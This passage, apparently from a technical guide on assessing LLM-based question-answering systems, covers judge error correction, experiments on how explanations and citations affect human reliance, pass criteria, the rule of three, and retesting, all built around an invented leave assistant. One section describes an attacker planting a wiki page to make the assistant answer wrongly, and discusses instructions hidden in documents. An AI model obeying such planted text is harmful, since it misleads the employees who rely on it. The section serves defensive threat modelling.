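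The precision of the correction depends on the hand check. If people confirm 200 right answers and the judge accepted 190 of them, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 91% to 98%. Even if the judge accepts exactly 10% of wrong answers, the corrected accuracy then lies between about 92% and 100%. Oumi reports hand-checking its judge of support on 25 accurate Overviews, which is a small sample for a claim of high confidence.

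The formula also applies to changes over time. With the invented rates, the rise from 85% to 91% becomes a rise from 88.2% to 95.3%. This assumes the judge makes the same errors on both versions of the product. A new model that writes longer or more hedged answers may be harder to grade, so each version needs its own hand check.

Judging support is more delicate, because errors on single claims accumulate. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims, independently of one another. It would pass an Overview with 13 claims, all supported, only 67% of the time ($0.97^{13}$). An assessor who reports results by answer should therefore measure the judge's errors by answer too.

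People can also check a sample of the judge's verdicts instead of starting from answers they know to be right or wrong. The estimated share of right answers is the share the judge accepted times the fraction of sampled acceptances that people confirm, plus the share it rejected times the fraction of sampled rejections that people overturn. Xu and colleagues collected the data for this by having two people regrade 100 verdicts, 20 from each of their five categories. The judge was right on 98 and too generous on the other two, which were both among the 40 verdicts in the two categories that count as supported.

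If those two claims really had no support, the estimated error rate among accepted claims is 5%, and the unsupported share rises from 11.0% to about 15.5%. But with only 40 checks, the error rate could plausibly be between under 1% and 17%, and the unsupported share between roughly 12% and 26%. The accepted categories contained 89% of all claims but received 40% of the checks. Giving them most of the checks would have narrowed these ranges considerably.

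## Whether explanations help people judge an answer

An audit can show that a product is right 91% of the time, but a user still has to decide whether to believe a particular answer. Explanations and citations are meant to help with that decision. Even a faithful explanation may not help, because the user may not understand it, may lack the time to check it, or may find it convincing when the answer is wrong.

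### Counting right and wrong answers separately

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. To measure how an explanation affects it, an assessor can run a small experiment:

1. Collect answers that are known to be right or wrong, with enough wrong ones to count.
2. Show each answer to some participants with the explanation and to others without it, at random.
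3. Ask them to accept or reject it, and let them check it in whatever ways they normally could.
4. Calculate the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers accepted.

In this invented example, employees judge 100 answers from the leave assistant, of which 80 are right.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
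| All answers accepted | 64 | 88 |
| Correct decisions | 68 | 76 |

With the explanation, employees accept more answers and make more correct decisions, but they also act on twice as many wrong answers. A company that measured only acceptance or correct decisions would miss this and call the explanation a success. If accepting a wrong answer loses four times as much as accepting a right one gains, the score falls from 24 to 8. Employees have also become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the gap between their acceptance rates for the two shrinks from 30 percentage points to 10. Correct decisions increased only because most answers were right, and accepting every answer would have produced 80.

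Experiments like this usually include far more wrong answers than a good product gives. People who rarely see errors may stop looking for them, so the results could overstate how careful users are.

### Predicting what the system will do

Simulatability is the extent to which an explanation lets people predict a system's behaviour. To measure it, one group of participants studies some of the system's answers with explanations, and another group studies them without. Both groups then predict how the system will answer a new or altered question, and the difference in their accuracy is the explanations' value. For example, an employee who learns that the leave assistant's answer depended on the word "full-time" might predict that it would change for a part-time worker. The test has to hide any explanation of the answer being predicted, since it could give that answer away. It also needs questions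 that the system gets wrong, because people can predict a right answer by working it out themselves.

Ye and colleagues ran a similar test without people when they used attribution scores to predict how models would react to edited inputs.

But predicting an answer is different from judging it. An employee might correctly predict that the assistant will say 22 days without realising that the figure comes from last year's handbook. Another might check the current handbook and reject the answer without knowing how the assistant works. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) warns that prediction tasks can lead to misleading conclusions about whether explanations improve decisions. Simulatability is therefore more useful to someone looking for faults in a system than to someone deciding whether to accept one answer.

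### Evidence that people can read or hear

González, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, found that evidence helped people judge answers. They assigned 75 crowdworkers to each of seven conditions and asked each worker to accept or reject 40 answers to real Google queries. Half the answers were right. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. All the evidence came from Wikipedia, and workers who received it also received the system's confidence. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

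| Information given with the answer | Spoken | Displayed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | not tested |
| Confidence | 68.1 | not tested |
| One sentence of evidence | 75.6 | 74.7 |
| A paragraph of evidence | 70.4 | 77.6 |
| A one-sentence summary written by a person | 71.3 | not tested |

The spoken paragraph took 30 to 40 seconds and did not reliably improve on confidence alone, but a single spoken sentence did. Nearly two-thirds of listeners thought the paragraph was too long, although over 85% of people who read the same text thought its length was right.

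Workers who received only the confidence accepted 40% of wrong answers, compared with 34% for those who also heard a spoken sentence and 30% for those who saw a displayed paragraph. The total scores imply that workers also accepted more right answers, rising from about 76% to about 85%, so they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The experiment probably overstates the benefit, because González and colleagues removed questions where the answer was correct but the evidence didn't support it. In real use, such cases would lead people to reject correct answers.

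Most of the remaining mistakes came from evidence that was plausible but didn't answer the question. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system named Anthony of Padua and cited a passage stating only that he was a Portuguese priest and friar. About a third of the mistakes came from words shared by the question and the evidence. When asked how many teams play in baseball's National League, the system answered 30, and its evidence stated that 30 teams play in the National League and American League, "with 15 teams in each league". People accepted the answer because the sentence resembled the question, much as the models Jia and Liang tested had.

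Asking people whether an explanation helped is a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. Half the workers who saw only the answer still said the responses had helped them decide.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Other experiments found that explanations made people accept more answers without helping them choose which to accept. Bansal and colleagues point out that in many earlier studies reporting a benefit, the system was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with help, but the model alone achieved 87.0%. Anything that persuaded people to agree with the model more often would have raised their score.

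One study chose tasks on which people and the model performed about equally well. One task used 20 multiple-choice questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which the model answered with 65% accuracy and unaided people with 67%. About 100 people took part in each condition. Showing them the model's answer and its confidence raised their accuracy by about a fifth. Adding an explanation made no reliable difference to overall accuracy, and explaining only the model's chosen answer lowered accuracy when that answer was wrong. Even so, 63% of participants who saw one version of the explanations found the model's assistance useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

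People wrote the LSAT explanations, including an argument for each wrong option, so the explanations didn't describe how the model reached its answer. The result is evidence about how readers respond to good arguments, which language models can now produce for almost any answer.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations written by a language model. Eighty crowdworkers, 16 in each of five conditions, judged whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. Some workers received ten retrieved passages, and others received a short explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those passages. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments, separately for claims where GPT-3.5's explanation reached the right verdict and claims where it did not.

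| Help given | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 49 |
| Retrieved passages | 79 | 54 |
| Explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |
| Arguments for and against the claim | 73 | 56 |

Over all the claims, workers with explanations were right 74% of the time and those with passages 73%. Workers took about one minute per claim with explanations, compared with two and a half with passages. But when an explanation was wrong, workers who read it did worse than those who received no help. GPT-3.5 was right on 78% of the claims, so workers would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it.

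At these rates, explanations lead to more correct judgments than passages when more than about 70% of the explanations are right. A more accurate model would make explanations look even better on average, although readers might still accept most of its remaining errors. With only 16 workers per condition, the experiment is too small to answer smaller questions, such as whether adding the passages to an explanation helps people catch its mistakes.

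### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of explanations from that of sources. They asked 308 people difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them prepared responses from an imaginary assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Each response gave an answer, either alone or with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both. The last two columns in the table follow from the first two.

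| Response contained | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | All answers accepted (%) | Correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 | 72.7 | 44.5 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 70.8 | 52.6 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 | 78.4 | 51.5 |

People accepted the fewest answers overall and made the most correct decisions when given sources alone, so a company that measured success by acceptance would have ranked the best design last. Which design is best depends on the system's accuracy, however. If the same acceptance rates held for an assistant that was right 90% of the time, providing both would lead to correct decisions in 74% of cases, compared with 69% for sources alone.

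Without explanations or sources, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. The sources were real and mostly accurate, and fake or irrelevant links might not have helped.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. Still, the finding fits the experiment with GPT-3.5, in which contradictions accounted for 40.7% of the cases where workers overruled a wrong explanation.

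In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 9 of 16 people treated ChatGPT's supporting details as a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answer. People who assume this may take a good argument for the answer as evidence that the system reasoned well.

### How often people open the sources

People opened at least one of Theta's sources in about 26% of the cases where it provided any, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source chose the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. Even so, they accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers.

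Other studies found similar or lower rates. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. For every assistant, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Twelve students are too few to rank the assistants, but the low rates are still striking because the students had been asked to judge accuracy.

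These figures are compatible with the high share of people who say they check answers. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), reported in *When Should I Trust This?*, 94.7% said that they verified answers some of the time, a group that would include someone who checks one answer in twenty. Being watched may also change behaviour. Participants in Kim and colleagues' preliminary study, who described their thoughts aloud to a researcher, opened sources 63.8% of the time.

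Even people who check an answer may not find independent evidence. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, observed 20 people using Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser. When participants checked facts, they often went to the same sources that Copilot had used, so they could easily miss an error in one of those sources.

### Citations and trust

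Citations can raise trust in an answer even if nobody opens them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) asked 4,927 American adults to rate answers taken from Google's AI Overviews. Adding reference links raised trust and willingness to share the answer, and the increase was the same when the links were broken or invented.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask their own questions and rate ChatGPT's answers. Citations increased trust even when they were taken at random from other people's questions, though relevant citations increased it more. Five citations did not increase trust more than one. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, and hovering over a citation to see its web address counted as a check. They gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, which may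 mean that doubt led them to check, that checking created doubt, or both.

Even the relevant citations in this experiment were post-rationalized, which readers had no way to see. ChatGPT wrote each answer first, and the researchers then searched for pages that matched it.

A higher trust rating doesn't always mean that people accept more wrong answers. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their final decision from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, but lowered their acceptance of the answer from 78.2% to 68.2%. An experiment that measured only confidence would have missed this drop in acceptance. User preferences are also a poor test of citations. *Search Arena* (2025), which compares search assistants by users' votes, found that people prefer answers with more citations, but reliance should be judged by whether the sources help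 people catch errors.

Confidence labels can also change people's impressions without helping them judge an answer. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63. Among those shown a confidence indicator, high confidence raised the rating about as much as correctness did, although the researchers had assigned the indicators without regard to whether the answer was right. In interviews with eight AI users, some thought a confidence percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant how much of the answer was accurate or came from the source.

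### What separates the good results from the bad

Evidence helped most when people could take it in quickly. A short quotation next to the answer should therefore be more useful than a link to a long page, and interviewees in Warren and colleagues' study preferred quotations for this reason. The evidence also has to tell readers something new. González and colleagues suggest that this is why their passages helped, whereas highlighting words in a review people have already read tells them nothing new. An LSAT explanation similarly adds an argument but no new facts.

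Someone who knows the subject can notice when an explanation is wrong, and many of Si and colleagues' workers said they trusted GPT-3.5 because they knew nothing about the topic. But in 46.4% of the cases where workers rejected a correct explanation, they had relied on a guess or on what they thought they knew, such as a memory of a tour of Alcatraz. Warren and colleagues found that people were more cautious about medical answers, giving them lower accuracy ratings, but were not noticeably better at distinguishing a normal dose of a blood pressure drug from one about five times too high.

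**Evidence against the answer.** Si and colleagues compared showing workers a single explanation with showing them arguments on both sides. The two-sided arguments raised workers' accuracy from 35% to 56% when the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the explanation was right. At those rates, two-sided arguments lead to more correct judgments only if fewer than 60% of single explanations are right. Bansal and colleagues tried showing the opposing argument only when the system was unsure. People agreed with the model less often when its confidence was low, but their overall accuracy did not reliably improve. They also had to work out the right answer themselves after rejecting the model's.

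Most participants in these experiments were crowdworkers, students or members of online panels answering questions outside their own profession. A doctor or lawyer may notice errors that these participants would miss, but may also have less time to open sources. For the leave assistant, an assessor should test personnel staff and new employees separately, because personnel staff may recognise a wrong entitlement at once, while new employees have only the assistant's explanation and the handbook page to judge it by.

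## Deciding whether to rely on the system

The same test results can justify relying on a system for one use and rejecting it for another. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), on a Singapore trial of testing AI applications, gives the example of healthcare, where the tolerance for invented statements may be very low. An assessor therefore needs to state the use before deciding which results would be good enough.

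### Writing the criteria before testing

For the leave assistant, the claim might be that its answers to employees' questions about leave follow from the current handbook, and that it declines to answer when the handbook doesn't cover the question. The claim should also state how people will use the answers. If the personnel department still approves every request, it will catch some wrong answers before anyone takes the leave.

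The assessor then writes down the harm each kind of error could cause. After a wrong answer, an employee might book flights for leave days they don't have, or miss the deadline for requesting parental leave. After a needless refusal, the employee has to send an email and wait a day. The assessor also uses these estimates to set the penalty in the answering threshold described earlier.

Finally, the assessor decides which results would lead to rejection. The table gives invented criteria.

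| Requirement | Test | Reject if |
|---|---|---|
| Answers are right | 400 random questions from last year's emails | The 95% range for accuracy extends below 90% |
| Answers follow the current handbook | 100 questions after changing the figures in a test copy | More than 5 answers keep the old figure |
| It declines when it should | 200 questions the handbook doesn't cover | It answers more than 20 |
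| It doesn't decline needlessly | 200 matching questions the handbook does cover | It declines more than 20 |
| It never misstates a legal deadline | 300 independent questions about deadlines | It gets any wrong |

To pass the first test, the assistant has to get about 372 of the 400 questions (93%) right. A score of 92% would fail because the true accuracy could plausibly be 89%.

A team should fix these limits before seeing any results, because people who have spent months on a system can easily find reasons to accept a disappointing score. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, calls for setting thresholds in the first of its three steps, before any testing. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced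 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, similarly advises evaluators to specify in advance why they are testing and exactly what they are measuring.

It also recommends a baseline, such as human performance, when the aim is to compare a system with the alternatives. If personnel staff answer 8% of emails wrongly, demanding 99% accuracy from the assistant could exclude a system that does better than the staff. Combining strict criteria can also exclude a good system. One with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests will pass all five only 59% of the time.

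### Why adversarial accuracy is not a failure rate in use

Adversarial accuracy would equal accuracy in use only if every real question were as hard as the test items. Suppose the leave assistant gets 92% of clean questions right and 70% of questions with a distractor in the context. If a share $\pi$ of real questions meets a distractor of the same kind, its expected accuracy is

$$A = (1-\pi)\times 92\% + \pi \times 70\%$$

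If one question in ten comes with a distractor, the assistant's overall accuracy is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 70% = 89.8%. It rises to 91.8% if one question in a hundred has a distractor, and falls to 81% if half do. If the assistant has to be right 90% of the time, it is accurate enough only when fewer than about 9% of questions come with a distractor.

To estimate $\pi$, which the adversarial test doesn't measure, the assessor reads the passages that the retriever returned for a random sample of logged questions. If the passages for 20 out of 200 questions contain a distractor like those in the test, $\pi$ is probably between 7% and 15%, which puts the expected accuracy between 88.7% and 90.5%. That range includes the 90% requirement, so the assessor needs a larger sample before deciding.

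This calculation can also count the effect of distractors twice. If the clean test used the live retriever on random questions, its 92% already reflects the distractors that the retriever normally returns. The weighting is appropriate only if the clean contexts exclude distractors.

Average accuracy can also hide who gets the wrong answers. The rules for full-time and part-time staff are similar, so part-time employees' questions may bring up a distractor nearly every time. Those employees would get right answers about 70% of the time, even though overall accuracy was close to 90%.

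**When an attacker chooses the questions,** the weighting is no longer valid. An employee who plants a page on the wiki can test it, find the questions it causes the assistant to get wrong, and target those. The assistant's failure rate on those questions could be near 100%, even though its average failure rate with distractors is 30%. The attacker also decides how many questions to affect, so $\pi$ can't be estimated from past frequencies.

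For attacks, the assessor should instead report the success rate under a stated threat model and the harm that one success would do. If that harm is unacceptable, the remedy has to limit what a successful attack can achieve. Current defences against instructions hidden in documents don't give full protection, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks and defences published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It suggests that designers assume such attacks are possible wherever a model reads untrusted text, and restrict how the model interacts with that text. One simple restriction is to have the personnel department approve each leave request, so that a planted page can mislead an employee but can't grant leave.

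### What a test with no failures shows

Suppose the leave assistant gets all 300 questions about deadlines right. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the questions are an independent random sample of those that employees ask, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ questions is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

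$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system answers all n test questions correctly, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 300 questions, the limit is 1%. If employees ask 20,000 questions about deadlines a year, a perfect test result is therefore compatible with about 200 wrong answers a year.

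When the assistant has no failures on a test, the usual formula for a margin of error gives zero, because it multiplies the observed accuracy by the observed failure rate. This makes the assistant appear certain to be perfect. Resampling the results at random, another common method, also gives a margin of zero because there are only correct answers to draw from. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against standard margins like these for any test with fewer than a few hundred questions.

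If the test does find failures, the assistant needs to pass more questions to support the same claim.

| Failures found | Highest plausible rate with 300 questions | Questions needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | about 300 |
| 1 | 1.6% | about 475 |
| 2 | 2.1% | about 630 |

A rule that allows no failures often rejects good systems. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting 300 questions right in a row. A company that would accept such an assistant needs a larger test that allows some failures.

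Repeated attempts cause the opposite error by making a lucky pass more likely. An assistant that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-question test by luck. If the vendor can try five fresh sets and report the best, that chance rises to 22%. A report should therefore include every attempt. Similarly, when the software library *evalci* (2026) compares several models, it corrects for all the comparisons, not just those the user might want to report.

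### Why variants of one question are not independent

An assessor could produce 300 questions by rewording each of 30 questions ten ways, but the assistant will probably retrieve the same handbook page for all ten versions and either read it correctly or misread it every time. If the versions always succeed or fail together, the assessor has run only 30 independent tests, and the highest plausible failure rate is about 10% instead of 1%.

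In real tests, the questions are usually partly dependent on one another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured the effect on three benchmarks using Anthropic's models. The table compares the correct standard error, which accounts for related questions, with the usual one. The last column divides the number of questions by the square of the ratio of the correct standard error to the usual one.

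| Benchmark | Questions | Independent groups | Ratio of standard errors | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about shared passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (maths problems in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (questions about shared passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP and RACE-H both ask several questions about each passage, yet the correction is large for one and small for the other, so an assessor must measure the dependence from the results. With *evalci*, this means resampling whole groups of related questions instead of single questions. If no question failed, the dependence can't be measured, and the cautious choice is to use the number of groups in the rule of three.

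Questions can be related even if they look different. For example, two questions about different kinds of leave may depend on the same badly scanned page or come from the same template. Grouping questions by the handbook page that contains the answer would catch the first case.

The rule of three also requires questions drawn at random from real use. If the leave assistant withstands 300 distractors written by a program, its failure rate on that program's distractors is probably below 1%. Its failure rate on employees' questions could be higher, because those questions include problems the program never generates.

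### What each kind of result adds to the case

A single valid failure refutes a claim that a system never does something, such as misstate a legal deadline, whereas an assessor rejects a claim about a failure rate only if there are too many failures. Assessors therefore benefit from deciding early which kind of claim the intended use requires.

A passed test supports the claim only for the changes tried. The leave assistant might ignore every distractor about other companies' leave policies and still follow last year's edition of its own handbook. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. They still consider testing useful because it can block many attacks and make the rest take too much effort for most attackers. But they advise organisations that rely on models in high-stakes settings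 to consider measures beyond adversarial testing.

An explanation proposes a cause, and the assessor needs an intervention to confirm it. Suppose the leave assistant gives 20 wrong answers, and attribution puts most of the weight on an archived handbook in 15 of them. The assistant may be preferring the older figures, or the archived page may simply come first in the context. The assessor can find out by moving the page to the end and then by removing it:

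- If the errors disappear when the page moves, its position was the cause.
- If they disappear only when the page is gone, its content was the cause.
- If they remain when the page is gone, the attribution was misleading.

Confirming the cause also helps the assessor estimate how much damage the fault does. They can find the topics on which the archived and current handbooks differ, look up how often employees ask about them, and use that frequency as $\pi$. The 20 errors alone would not show which other questions are at risk.

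If an attribution and an intervention disagree, the intervention is better evidence. Even an attribution that highlights the right sentence shouldn't count towards accepting the system until the assessor has changed that sentence and seen the answer change with it.

### Reporting the results and testing again

A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model and reports its test results. A system card does the same for a model together with its safeguards. Both help customers choose a model, but neither can cover a customer's own documents, retriever and instructions, which determine much of what a RAG system gets wrong. The table compares both kinds of card with other proposed practices.

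| Practice | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model or system card | Shows the developer's own results before purchase | Does not cover the customer's documents or settings |
| Private adversarial test set | The developer cannot train on it | Outsiders cannot check its reference answers |
| Retesting after each change | Finds new faults before users do | Misses changes that nobody announced |
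| Monitoring in use | Covers the questions people really ask | Finds faults after people have acted on the answers |
| Independent evaluator | Has less interest in a good result | Often has less access to the system |

A report of test results should allow someone else to repeat the test. It should include the date, the model version, the system prompt, a copy of the document index, the number of questions and the number of independent groups. Miller recommends giving the standard error beside every score. If evaluators adjust prompts or marking rules between runs, the International Network advises them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

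Private test sets lose their value once developers have used them to fix faults, so the assessor needs new questions of the same kind for the final decision. NIST has started a programme in which developers can't see the test data in advance. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the programme will first cover models that process both images and text, so it can't yet replace private testing of a QA system.

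**Retesting** is necessary whenever the model, the document index or the system prompt changes, because an improvement in one can expose a fault in another. For instance, a model that follows its context more closely will also follow an outdated page more closely. Since running the full test after every handbook edit would be impractical, the assessor could ask the questions that depend on the edited pages, plus a fixed set covering everything else, and keep the full test for a new model or retriever. Asking a few dozen fixed questions every day can reveal that a provider has changed its model without notice.

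Comparing two versions on the same questions makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the leave assistant got 360 of 400 questions right before an update and 348 after it. If the two versions answered different questions, the 3-point drop would have a margin of error of about 4.4 points and could be chance. If they answered the same questions, and 21 answers went from right to wrong while 9 went from wrong to right, the margin would be about 2.7 points, so the drop would probably be real. Miller calls using the same questions a free reduction in uncertainty. The assessor can also start looking for the cause of the drop in the 21 new errors.

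Monitoring can't rely on complaints, because an employee who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain. If the personnel department checks 50 randomly chosen answers each month and finds no errors in a year, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 0.5%. This assumes that the answers were independent and that the system didn't change, but the system probably will change over a year.

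Independent evaluators have already tested systems of this type. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes the company's work with IMDA and Singapore Airlines to test the airline's RAG search assistant. The partners wanted to give others a method for testing similar systems. Because Resaro ran the test with the airline and wrote the account itself, the paper is better evidence that outside testing is practical than that the assistant is reliable.

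### What the law and official guidance ask for

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Systems built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, are also high-risk.

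These duties do not apply yet because the AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses (originally 2 August 2026) and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It doesn't name an explanation method or set a minimum score for one. Article 15 covers robustness and cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in those provisions. A company whose system is high-risk will therefore probably need legal advice as well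 as test results.

The leave assistant deals with employment, but that alone may not determine whether it is high-risk, because a tool that explains a handbook differs from one that decides who gets leave. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* that the European Commission has drafted guidelines on this classification.

The voluntary NIST classification by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks by system type, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It includes the poisoning of a RAG system's documents. An assessor can use it to check a threat model for omissions. It deliberately does not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application. It does recommend measuring accuracy and robustness together, since improving one can worsen the other. It also recommends that researchers who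 propose a defence try to break it themselves.

NIST has since published more general guidance on evaluation:

- NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. It covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results.
- Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) describe statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question as well as the uncertainty in a model's accuracy.
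- NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft four-stage method that organisations can use to design assessments for their own purposes. NIST took comments on it until 6 October 2026.

IMDA's guide fits the leave assistant most closely. It explicitly covers question-answering systems and counts false statements about company policies as hallucinations. Its tests check whether answers are accurate and grounded in their sources, how the system handles questions outside its subject, and whether it resists instructions hidden in documents. It recommends testing the whole application first, then testing components such as the retriever to find the causes of any failures.

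Neither IMDA nor the International Network provides a pass mark. IMDA rejects a universal one because a medical diagnosis application needs a different level of accuracy from a general enquiry service, so it leaves each organisation to set its own. The International Network's guidance excludes both adversarial testing and the interpretation of results, but it does advise checking automated marking against human judgements on a representative sample. This check gives the error rates needed to correct for mistakes in the automated marking. A vendor could follow all of this guidance and still have a system that is wrong too often for the buyer's purpose, so the buyer should ask for the results and compare them with its own criteria.
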